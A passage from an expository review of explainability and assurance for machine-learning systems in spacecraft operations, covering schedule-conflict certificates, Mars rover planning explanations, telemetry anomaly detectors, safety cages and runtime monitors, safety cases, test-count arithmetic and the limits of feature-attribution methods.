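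"Smallest" means only that the set has no unnecessary members. If two separate contradictions block the same request, the method finds only one of them. Suppose the forecast showed heavy cloud at 09:00 too. The cloud and deadline rules would be enough to block the image, but a program that removed the cloud rule first would still produce the same certificate. An operator who booked an earlier contact would see the request rejected again. Khan's design guards against this by solving the whole problem again before it recommends a change.

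Sometimes a rejected request would fit only if it displaced more valuable ones. The program then lists those requests and the value the mission would lose. It can also search for the smallest change that would get a request accepted, such as raising the cloud limit from 20 to 28 per cent.

Khan tested the certificates on ten requests to three radar satellites, only one of which could reach the single ground station. Seven requests were impossible. Their certificates cited 15 constraints, all of which passed the soundness checks. Changes of the kind the certificates pointed to made all seven requests possible. Khan also ran the program with eight random seeds, and the explanations were identical in every run.

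For comparison, he built a post-hoc tool that inspected the finished schedule and reported what blocked each request's most promising opportunity. For two of the seven requests, the tool reported an obstacle that was not a cause of the rejection. Three requests were impossible because of two kinds of obstacle together, and the tool missed one of the two each time. An operator who relied on it could pay for an extra ground contact and still not get the image.

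As Khan points out, soundness and stability follow from how the algorithm works, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that he programmed it correctly. He also designed the rival tool and scored it against his own certificates. He accepts that a version of that tool that looked at several opportunities would blame the wrong obstacle less often. The correctness results come from one scenario, and no satellite operators took part. Khan is the only author and works for a company, Serana AI in Vancouver. Still, the central claim is a matter of logic that others can check, so it depends less on the size of the trial than most claims about explanations do. Speed should not be a problem on the ground, since the program needed less than 15 seconds for typical batches of 25 to 50 requests and 14 minutes for 200.

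### Explainable planning for the Perseverance rover

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has used a similar idea on Mars for years. Its ground scheduler, Copilot, places the rover's activities in order of priority and never moves one once it is placed. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how a tool called Crosscheck explains why an activity does not fit. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler on shorter parts of the list to find the earliest point at which the activity would have failed. It then checks which times each constraint allows. If every constraint allows some time, it checks the constraints in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination with no time in common. With realistic plans, it has never needed more than three.

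*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an activity that had to run at the same time as another, although both needed the same equipment. A planner who sees this would probably drop the requirement to run them together. The developers held weekly sessions with the mission's science planners, who could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change. Some of Crosscheck's terms were unfamiliar, and new users needed training. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) also argues that developers could hardly adapt Crosscheck to several users with competing preferences.

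*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that Crosscheck was part of daily operations by March 2021. In October 2023 the mission began using a planner on the rover, with the same core algorithm. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that this planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days by late September 2025, and that no anomaly had forced the team to return to the old method.

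This is an excellent record, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to explanations. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) recall in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that earning trust was often harder than writing the software. The team tested the planner on the ground and then on Mars, trained more than 150 staff, and at first let it shift the timing of activities but not their order. Waldram (2025) writes in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that operators came to trust it once they were used to the constraints, developers had validated the ground model, and the rover was saving time and energy. None of these accounts measures what Crosscheck contributed.

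Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization*, found early signs that a display of possible schedules made operators more confident in the scheduler and more likely to adopt it. But confidence is a weak measure. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) treats the contrast between what users report and how they behave in tests as the key to judging explanations.

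### Arguments about a learned scheduler

Khan's solver and the rover's planner both follow rules that people wrote. In *Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation*, Powell and Riccardi (2024) explain the decisions of a scheduler that learned by trial and error, which is harder. At each moment, the scheduler chooses whether to take an image, analyse one, send one to the ground or stay idle. Their method lists the arguments for and against each action, gives each a weight and adds up the weights. For example, having a ground station in view adds 1 to the total for sending data, and not having one subtracts 5. The list also includes the probability that the scheduler gave to the action.

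Including that probability makes some of the explanations circular. In one published example, the scheduler sent down an image of target 4 (total 4.01) instead of target 7 (total 2.12). The weights for power, mission goal, stored image and ground station were identical, so the difference came entirely from the scheduler's own probabilities, 0.97 and 0.03. The method counts each probability twice, once as support for an action and again as an attack on its rival, so it explains the choice of target 4 only by the fact that the scheduler gave it a higher probability. A second example has the same flaw. The third is better, because the rejected target was out of view. Powell and Riccardi present these three actions out of 9,000 and report no test with operators. Their method can confirm that an action was possible, but it often cannot explain why the scheduler chose it over another possible action.

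### Wrong constraints and neural perception

A certificate proves that a request conflicts with the rules as written, but those rules may be wrong. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with Perseverance's new planning system by early 2025. The causes included inconsistent power models and mistakes about which activities could run in parallel. None of the anomalies made the team stop using the planner.

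The ground model was also too cautious, and predicted that the battery would run lower than it did. Crosscheck could therefore correctly report that an activity broke the model's energy limit, even though the rover would have had enough energy to do it. The team now marks some activities as optional, so that the rover does them only if it has time and power to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96 per cent of these optional activities went ahead. Readable rules do make modelling errors like this easier to correct, because engineers can compare each assumption with what the rover experienced.

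Neural perception is a more basic problem. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove along waypoints chosen by vision-language models, which process both images and text. Human planners normally choose the waypoints (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). No list of constraints defines a dangerous rock, so the models' choices can't be explained by removing constraints one at a time. Perception can also affect a scheduler through its inputs. If a neural network wrongly forecasts heavy cloud, the scheduler may reject an image on a clear day, and its explanation may correctly identify the cloud rule as the reason.

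For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network actually computes its answer from these comparisons. So far such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though identifying birds is a very different task from landing on the Moon. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so an engineer could see that it had matched a shadow to a crater rim without knowing why it treated the two as alike.

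### What simpler telemetry detectors give up

Telemetry consists of named physical quantities, so Rudin's claim about accuracy ought to have a good chance of holding there. One of the simple detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested on ESA's data, ECOD, asks how unusual each channel's reading is and adds up the answers:

$$\text{score}=-\sum_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of past readings in channel $j$ that were at least as extreme as the present one. A reading with $p_j = 0.001$ adds about 6.9 to the score, and one with $p_j = 0.5$ adds about 0.7. An engineer can see exactly how much each channel contributed to an alarm without using LIME or Shapley values.

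The table compares ECOD with whichever of three neural networks had the best combined score in each test.

| Test | Network: alarms that were correct | Network: events caught | ECOD: alarms that were correct | ECOD: events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, six channels | 50% | 23% | 60% | 25% |
| Mission 1, all channels | 83% | 63% | 8% | 43% |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | 78% | 53% | 76% | 20% |
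| Mission 2, all channels | 24% | 69% | 19% | 21% |

Using the simple detector, ECOD, sacrificed no performance on six channels from Mission 1, but on all of that mission's channels it was close to useless because so few of its alarms were correct. This is probably because ECOD treats each channel separately, so adding channels raises the chance that one of them shows a harmless extreme. ECOD also cannot detect that a heater is on while the temperature beside it falls, if each reading is ordinary by itself.

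However, this comparison does not test simplicity alone, because the networks learned from labelled faults and ECOD had no labels. The exact figures also need some caution, because the combined scores Nguyen and colleagues give for the simple detectors do not follow from the precision and recall they report.

Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, offer a fairer comparison for one part of a detector. Their entry came first on the public leaderboard of a competition on Mission 1 data and third on the private one. It uses many decision-tree models to score individual channels and a final model to combine the scores. On the private test data, with the same short segments of telemetry, a final model using logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, scored 88.6 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for a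 more complicated tree model and 84.2 for a neural network. Making the last step readable therefore lowered the score by only 0.1 points relative to the best alternative. The detector as a whole is still opaque, because an engineer can see which group of channels triggered the alarm but not what the tree models detected in them.

Neither study tests a fully readable detector trained on labelled faults, so neither provides the comparison needed to evaluate Rudin's argument. ESA's data set has the labels, so a team could train a short list of rules on it and publish the results alongside those of the neural networks. Under Rudin's weaker rule, anyone selling ESA an opaque detector would have to do much the same.

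## The case for relying on tests, limits and independent monitors

Rudin and the PINEBERRY team disagree about how people should come to understand a model, but both want someone to understand it. Many safety engineers would base assurance on measures that don't require this understanding. They would test the model under the conditions it will meet, limit what its outputs can do, and have separate software check each output before the spacecraft acts on it. Developers could still use explanations to find bugs, but approval of the model would not depend on those explanations.

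A model can harm a spacecraft only through what it outputs or fails to output. ECSS gives the example of a model that controls the pressure in propulsion pipes. If a simple rule blocks every command above the pipes' limit, the model cannot burst a pipe by commanding too much pressure, however it produced the command. Engineers can review the rule's code and test it at the boundary. The rule also acts immediately, without anyone having to read an explanation. Retraining the model creates a need for new explanations but does not change the pipes' limit.

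Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two specialists in dependable software, make the general argument in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that projects should treat learned models as untrusted black boxes, because engineers don't know exactly how they work, and have guards check them from outside while they run. They want "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", and think that attempts to make the model itself trustworthy usually provide little credible assurance. Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), treats explanations as further outputs that need checking. They don't think tests are enough, though, because engineers must still know how the whole system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on.

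### How a safety cage works

European space engineers call this kind of guard a safety cage. It is conventional software that checks a model's outputs and overrides them when they leave verified limits. Its designers begin by listing the ways each part could fail and how each failure would affect the mission. ECSS gives the example of a lander whose model estimates the distance to the Moon's surface, which determines when the engines fire. The cage should concentrate on preventing late firing, because that would crash the lander, whereas early firing would waste fuel that the lander may be able to spare.

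The designers then identify the catastrophic states, such as hitting the surface at speed, and the warning states that come before them, from which the spacecraft can still recover. Each safety rule pairs a condition with an intervention, which either blocks a change or forces one. For the lander, the cage could work like this:

1. The learned model and a conventional algorithm estimate the distance in parallel. The conventional estimate is less precise but more dependable.
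2. The cage compares the incoming sensor data with the data used to train and test the model. Unfamiliar data is a reason to doubt the model's estimate.
3. The cage compares the two estimates. If they are close, the lander uses the model's.
4. If they are far apart, the cage treats this as a warning, and a gate applies fixed rules to decide which estimate to use. ECSS suggests giving the conventional algorithm more say as the lander nears the ground.
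5. If the gate overrides the model, the lander falls back on the conventional estimate. The cage records the inputs and outputs for engineers to investigate later.

Suppose the conventional algorithm estimates the lander's altitude at 470 metres and is accurate to within 50. The cage would accept an estimate of 500 metres from the model but reject one of 900, because using it would delay the engines. It must do this quickly enough for the engines to respond in time. ECSS also warns that switching to the fallback can take a spacecraft through unsafe states, so designers have to test the switch as well as the two algorithms.

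ECSS generally advises against using learned models in the cage: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". For the most critical applications covered by the handbook, it also calls for limiting the hardware that the model and cage share, such as memory and power supplies.

The cage lets engineers treat the model less strictly. ECSS sorts software into categories from A, the most critical, to D. A docking model that could cause a catastrophic collision belongs in category A if nothing compensates for its errors, and the handbook does not cover that category. With a suitable safeguard, the model drops to category B, but any software in the safeguard is then in category A. The strictest requirements therefore apply to a smaller program that engineers know how to verify, rather than to the model.

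The cage does not use explanations while it runs. ECSS still advises projects to favour explainable models where possible, because their errors are easier to understand, but it cautions that each explanation method gives only a partial picture. It expects that better methods, including explainability methods, will eventually let some models operate without a cage.

### The arithmetic, and errors with a shared cause

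Suppose a model is wrong once in 100 demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the spacecraft needs an output. Suppose also that the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. Then

$$P(\text{undetected error})=P(\text{model wrong})\times P(\text{monitor misses it}\mid\text{model wrong})=\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

In a million demands, the model makes 10,000 errors and the monitor misses ten of them. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to build a model that is wrong only once in 100,000 demands.

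The monitor will also reject some correct outputs. If it rejects one in 100 of them, it will override about 999 wrong outputs and 990 correct ones in 100,000 demands. About half the overrides would needlessly move the spacecraft to a less precise fallback. Tighter limits catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

A more serious weakness lies in the second probability. It is the monitor's miss rate on the occasions when the model is wrong, and those may be exactly the occasions when the monitor struggles too. Suppose that 5 per cent of the model's errors happen when low sunlight dazzles a camera that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor misses half of those. It still misses only one in 1,000 of the others. The result is

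$$0.01\times(0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.5)\approx0.00026$$

or about one undetected error in 3,850 demands, 26 times as many as before. Tests in good light would not reveal the difference.

The same problem could affect one of ECSS's examples, in which a spacecraft approaching another uses an image-recognition model to estimate the distance between them. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines predictions of motion with measurements, calculates a range of plausible distances. If the model's estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can ignore the model and rely on other sensors, or manoeuvre away. ECSS does not specify which measurements the filter uses. If they include the model's own recent estimates, a slowly growing error could shift the plausible range too, and the check might never detect it.

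In aviation, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a similar arrangement with two protections against this: the monitor receives trusted inputs, and engineers must show that no failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail. These protections help, but they don't prove independence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate the assumption that two components fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates is unsafe without further justification. A guard simple enough for engineers to verify completely is better than one that is merely different, because its code contributes no errors of its own, although a bad sensor can still make it respond incorrectly.

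Bloomfield and Rushby are also more willing than ECSS to let one learned model guard another. They point out that perception is difficult without AI, so a guard on a perception system may need AI too. ECSS's rule is safer where a conventional algorithm can do the checking, for example by comparing a distance with a laser rangefinder reading. But no simple formula can check whether a shadow is a crater, so a project that followed the rule strictly might have no way to check its hazard detector.

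### Safety cases and AMLAS

Many engineers use a safety case to connect tests, limits and monitors to a conclusion about safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by a test result, a design rule or a record. Engineers can then see gaps that test reports alone would not show.

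Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adapt the idea to learned components. Their method, developed at the University of York, has six stages:

1. **Scoping:** engineers work out which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the learned component.
2. **Requirements:** they turn these into safety requirements for the model.
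3. **Data:** they specify, collect and check the data.
4. **Learning:** they train the model and test it during development.
5. **Verification:** they check the finished model against its requirements.
6. **Deployment:** they install the model in the larger system and test the two together.

At each stage, engineers fill in a template for part of the argument and attach the evidence. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one. Suppose a docking camera must measure distance to within half a metre once the target is 20 metres away. In the requirements stage, engineers might turn this into a maximum error, in pixels, for locating the target's outline. In the data stage, they would check that the images cover every sun angle expected during the approach.

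At the scoping stage, Hawkins and colleagues let engineers set weaker requirements for a learned component when a non-learned one, such as a safety cage, provides redundancy. With the monitor in the arithmetic above, they could accept one error in 100 from the model instead of one in 100,000. Human oversight can also justify weaker requirements, but engineers must account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

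AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its argument depends on the wider system's requirements being correct. It also focuses on models trained on labelled data before use, so the German control centre's ATHMoS detector, which learns from unlabelled telemetry, is outside that focus. None of AMLAS's 17 activities is devoted to explanations.

### How space projects adapt these methods

*Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) presents Aerosafe, a version of AMLAS from the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. AMLAS does not fully match the reviews that a European space project must pass, so Aerosafe places the training, verification and deployment activities within those reviews. The amount of work depends on the software's category. Category C needs basic testing and documentation. Category B adds checks that the data is representative and an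 independent examination of the model. Category A calls for formal verification (mathematical proof that the software has a required property), redundancy and continuous monitoring. In the resulting safety case, the engineers state how confident they are in each part.

Petrucci lists explainability among the things that assessors of learned models need, along with data analysis and tests against hostile inputs and radiation faults, but later lists it as an unsolved challenge. He places his hope in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for each connection and which he considers easier to interpret than ordinary neural networks. He is therefore close to Rudin on the choice of model, although his method relies mainly on verification. His presentation gives no results from applying Aerosafe to a spacecraft.

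*Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the Canadian company MDA Space and the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs. It concerns a model on the ground that looks for anomalies in telemetry from robots in space. The existing rule-based checks and the operators' own review continue alongside the model. The operators see all the results and make the decisions.

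Their safety case has two main branches. In one, they argue that the AI's possible actions are bounded, and in the other, that adding the AI reduces the overall safety risk. They split the second branch by whether there is an anomaly and then by whether the model catches it. They also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and try to answer them, though some answers are unfinished.

One of the main doubts is that operators may become complacent. Suppose operators alone catch 80 per cent of anomalies and are then given a detector that catches 63 per cent, as the best one did on all channels of Mission 1 in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. If the operators stay as alert as before, and they and the detector miss anomalies independently, only about 7 per cent go unnoticed. If the operators stop looking and wait for the detector, 37 per cent go unnoticed, compared with 20 per cent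 without the detector. The case for the detector therefore depends on how operators behave as well as on test scores.

Gasperski and colleagues also test the model in two ways. In metamorphic testing, they take an input that the model handles correctly, change it in a way that should have a known effect, and check the new output. For example, shifting a normal recording by one second should not make it look abnormal. The best models failed 30 of 150 such tests, and also 30 of 150 for each of four other changes. The identical figures are odd, and the team does not explain them. Still, the tests exposed differences between what engineers expected and what the models did, without using explanations of the models' outputs.

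Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for a chosen number of inputs at a time. The models passed all 21 tests that varied one input at a time and 96.6 per cent of the 3,970 tests that used combinations of four. In the larger set, they caught nearly all the anomalies but wrongly flagged half the normal cases. The overall pass rate implies that fewer than one test in 200 was a normal case, so the false-alarm rate is based on very few examples. The team calls all these results preliminary. Its published argument and tests do not include explanations.

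The ESA-funded PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-board Software (PASSIONS)* (2023) goes furthest in combining methods. For highly critical onboard software, the consortium would require formal verification, always supplement it with tests, and still put the model in a safety cage. It took this position after trying the available verification tools, which worked only for particular kinds of model and were not mature enough for industrial use. Its list of software qualities includes explainability, performance and robustness, among others. The consortium had not yet applied its approach to a real case.

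The three trials in ESA's newer verification and validation project with KP Labs and Airbus could supply some of that missing experience. The team is writing recommendations and hopes to help extend the ECSS handbook and establish a standard for the whole industry. The project's description does not mention explanations, although KP Labs also works on PINEBERRY.

American engineers have put more emphasis on users' understanding. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, developed a Framework for Trusted AI to guide how projects build, assess and control AI. In *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework*, Mandrake, Doran and colleagues (2022) applied it to two JPL projects. One is a set of algorithms to make rovers safer and more productive, and the other combines instruments and software to search for life on an icy moon. The team interviewed JPL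 staff about what they needed in order to trust such systems. They describe the problem as ensuring both that the algorithms perform as desired and that users understand and trust how they operate. An explanation could help users understand and trust the algorithms, but even a good one would not establish that they perform as desired.

### How many tests would be enough

The main objection to relying on tests is that the rarest failures require an impractical number of them. Let $p$ be the highest acceptable chance of failure on one demand. If a system fails at exactly that rate, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $p$, engineers need a run of successes so long that this chance falls to 5 per cent:

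$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

It takes about 300 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100. For a rate below one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 474,000 if one test fails.

A monitor does not remove this problem. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's errors, engineers need to see it catch about 3,000 errors in a row. If the model is wrong once in 100 demands, collecting 3,000 natural errors takes 300,000 demands, the same number as before. Injecting artificial errors is much faster, but engineers must then argue that these resemble the real ones, including those in which a dazzled camera causes both the model and the monitor to err.

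The tests must also be independent and represent the conditions of service. ATHMoS gets about 17,500 windows a year from each parameter, so collecting 300,000 windows from one parameter would take about 17 years, and overlapping windows are not independent. Simulation can supply more cases, but only of conditions that someone has thought to include. More recordings of battery faults from eclipse season would not show how the system performs during the rest of the year.

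An anomaly detector's dangerous failure is often a missed alarm. An independent monitor can stop a bad command by comparing it with a limit, but it has no equally simple way to recognise that an alarm is missing. Conventional limit checks should run alongside the detector, but operators want a learned detector largely for the faults that those checks miss. The case for monitors is therefore much stronger for docking and engine control than for telemetry monitoring.

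### Explanations as part of a safety case

This still leaves explanations a smaller role. Two members of the AMLAS team helped write *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021), which builds a safety argument for a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. The paper uses counterfactuals and scores for each input's importance as evidence for particular claims in the argument. It concludes that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety.

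The same approach could be applied to an invented detector of battery faults:

| Claim in the safety case | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The training data covers the conditions of service | Records of seasons, operating modes and battery age | A sign of a gap, such as heavy reliance on the sun sensor |
| The detector catches battery faults | Tests on separate recordings and simulated faults | Help in finding out why it missed one |
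| Harmless changes do not trigger alarms | Metamorphic tests | Examples of changes that would trigger or clear an alarm |
| The detector cannot send a dangerous command | A design with no command link | Nothing |

This is a better use of explanations than using them to justify the whole model. In Gasperski and colleagues' terms, reliance on the sun sensor would be a defeater for the claim about the training data. Engineers could address it by finding battery faults from another season, removing the sensor and retraining the detector, or approving the detector only for eclipse season. Each option changes the safety case in a way an assessor can check.

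Jia and colleagues show where explanations can fit into an argument, but not that assessors who receive them make better decisions. Their only example is a medical system, and a ventilated patient's readings are very different from a spacecraft's. Any team that borrows the approach also has to claim in its safety case that the explanation method correctly describes the model, and support that claim with evidence.

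## Whether explanations describe what the model computes

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that an explanation with one of these properties does not necessarily have the other. If an explanation attributes a battery alarm to the sun sensor, an engineer cannot tell by looking at it whether the detector relies on that sensor or the explanation method made a mistake. An explanation that names the battery's temperature is no more reliable, because the detector may still rely on the sun sensor.

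Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. The field also has no agreed standard. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with metrics for evaluating explanations without human judges, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The most common test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change more than it does when researchers remove inputs at random. The test can mislead when inputs duplicate each other. If a detector averages two neighbouring thermometers and can work with either alone, removing one may change the output very little, even though the detector uses both.

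Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. This erases what the model learned, so its explanations should change. If the explanation map for a radar image still outlines the ship, the method is probably tracing edges in the image rather than describing the model. A method that fails this test has a serious flaw, but passing is only weak evidence that its explanations are accurate, because an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly.

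Researchers can also test explanations on models when they already know which inputs matter. If they write the model themselves, or plant a shortcut in it, they can check whether the explanation identifies those inputs. Knowing what caused a fault recorded in the data is less useful. If a heater failed and the explanation points to the sun sensor, the explanation may still be faithful, because a bad detector may have relied on that sensor.

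### Removing part of a telemetry signal

As with Shapley values, "removing" an input means replacing it with a filler. For a photograph, the filler might be a grey patch. A suitable filler is harder to find for telemetry, and hardest for an anomaly detector, because it is designed to react to signals that look wrong. If an engineer replaces ten minutes of a battery's temperature readings with zeros, the curve drops from 20 degrees to zero and then jumps back. The anomaly score may go up even though the engineer has removed the evidence of the fault.

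Using the average temperature makes the jumps smaller but can still show the battery cooling while its heater is on. CoMTE's borrowed curves avoid the jumps but may also not fit the other channels.

The choice of filler can even reverse a ranking. In the invented forecast from earlier, a component warms by 10 degrees, and window A has a Shapley value (its average added effect over all orders) of 7 against 3 for window B. Now suppose an engineer uses a different filler for each missing window. The forecasts with only one window change, but the model and the real telemetry stay the same:

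| | Original filler | New filler |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with neither window | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast with A alone | 4 | 1 |
| Forecast with B alone | 0 | 5 |
| Forecast with both | 10 | 10 |
| **Shapley value of A** | 7 | 3 |
| **Shapley value of B** | 3 | 7 |
| Fall in the forecast if A is removed | 10 | 5 |
| Fall in the forecast if B is removed | 6 | 9 |

With the new filler, A adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 3. B adds 5 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, for an average of 7. An engineer who had concluded that A mattered most would now conclude that B did.

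The last two rows show that a removal test does not establish which ranking is correct. Removing A has the larger effect with the original filler, but removing B has the larger effect with the new one. Each ranking therefore passes the test that uses its own filler and fails the other. The scores behind each ranking add up to 10, so the sum doesn't distinguish them either.

Neither ranking is simply wrong, because each compares the real telemetry with a different alternative. The engineer has to choose a meaningful alternative, such as the same part of the orbit on a quiet day. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that developers should report them with the ranking. A list of important windows is incomplete evidence for an assessor unless the developer also reports the filler.

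Unrealistic inputs can also hide a dependence completely. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a two-input model for which all the real data points lie on a ring. The model's output depends on input 1, but input 1 gets a score of zero at every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for calculating Shapley values, usually fills in a missing input with values from other data points. Many of the resulting combinations lie off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's outputs there so that the effects cancelled out. An auditor who averaged the scores over the real data would wrongly conclude that the model ignored input 1.

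Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that the problem can be fixed by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that every input takes its usual values but in random combinations. If an input's average score is still close to zero, removing it would have little effect on the model's output. An auditor could use this to show that a detector does not depend on the sun sensor. However, shuffled telemetry pairs heater currents with temperatures from other orbits, so a high score may only reflect how the detector behaves in states the spacecraft can never reach.

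An explanation method can instead fill gaps only with values that fit the known inputs, but it may then give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Suppose a detector reads only a temperature, and a heater's current always rises and falls with it. Anyone who knows the current can work out the temperature, and therefore the detector's output. The Shapley method then splits the credit equally between the two, even though the detector never reads the current. If the current were a forbidden input, an auditor would get a false alarm.

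### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better fillers will not solve every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

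Here $\phi_j$ is the score of input $j$, $f(x)$ is the output being explained, and $\mu$ is the baseline. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the real input.

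The theorem concerns how the output would change if an input changed somewhat, which engineers often want to know. An invented detector whose only input is a temperature shows why the scores may not help. At 20 degrees its output is 0.5, and its average output over the archive is 0.1. Completeness requires the temperature's score to be the difference, 0.4. The score would be 0.4 whether the output was flat or rose steeply between 18 and 22 degrees. Changing the detector's outputs at much higher temperatures would also change the score, even with the same behaviour around 20 degrees.

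Linearity extends this argument to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model with both. Now suppose an engineer uses the score to decide whether a model responds to small changes in an input. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model that does respond, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one that does not. Then

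$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin flip scores exactly 1, so the engineer has no guarantee of doing better than chance.

The proof makes the mild assumptions that the set of possible models includes simple functions made of straight pieces, which is true of ordinary neural networks, and that some of the baseline data lie away from the case being explained. The guarantee is demanding, though, because it must hold for every possible model, including some that training may never produce. The theorem therefore does not rule out that the scores are informative for a particular trained forecaster. In the researchers' experiments on eight standard data sets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case.

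Some approaches escape the theorem:

- **Linear models:** if the model is a weighted sum, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- **Gradients:** the slope of the output at the real input gives the right answer for very small changes, though it can mislead for larger ones.
- **Repeated queries:** an engineer can vary the input, run the model each time and see what happens.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model would be enough to check whether its output depends on a group of ten inputs, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. The check would never report a dependence that doesn't exist, and it would find a real one more than 90 per cent of the time. A computer on the ground could often do that many runs easily, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could check thousands of telemetry readings together.

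*Feature Attribution from First Principles (2025)* proposes giving up completeness as too restrictive and building scores from very simple functions whose explanation is obvious. That would remove one of the theorem's conditions, but it would also sacrifice one of the main attractions of Shapley values, that the scores add up to the output.

For PINEBERRY, the theorem matters most for ShapTS, because ShapTS uses Shapley values to explain a neural forecaster. An engineer should not read a window's high score as a prediction of what would happen if that window changed. The theorem does not cover CoMTE, because CoMTE reports the result of a particular change instead of a set of scores. It does not cover LIME either, because LIME's scores need not add up in the required way, but those scores may still be wrong.

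Retraining causes a different problem when inputs are correlated. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may rely mainly on one of them, and retraining with a different random seed can produce a model that relies mainly on the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. A faithful ranking must change when the model relies on the other input, so a ranking that never changes must either be wrong for some of the models or leave the two inputs tied.

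The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which cut the rate of ranking flips to below 1 per cent. They also recommend reporting a tie when the inputs are interchangeable. This approach works well for learning about the data but is less helpful to an assessor who has to approve a particular detector, because the average describes a group of models and the spacecraft will use only one.

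The result also affects PINEBERRY's check for poisoned data, which compares a forecaster's important windows before and after retraining. Neighbouring windows of telemetry are often strongly correlated, so their importance ranking could change with the random seed alone. The team could retrain the forecaster several times on trusted data to learn how much change is normal, and investigate only larger shifts.

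### The dispute over Shapley values

Some critics think the usual Shapley values are wrong in principle, even when calculated exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses an example with two on/off inputs, which could stand for a heater and sunlight. When the heater is on, the model forecasts 1 degree of warming with or without sunlight. When the heater is off, it forecasts 1.5 degrees in sunlight and −0.5 in shadow.

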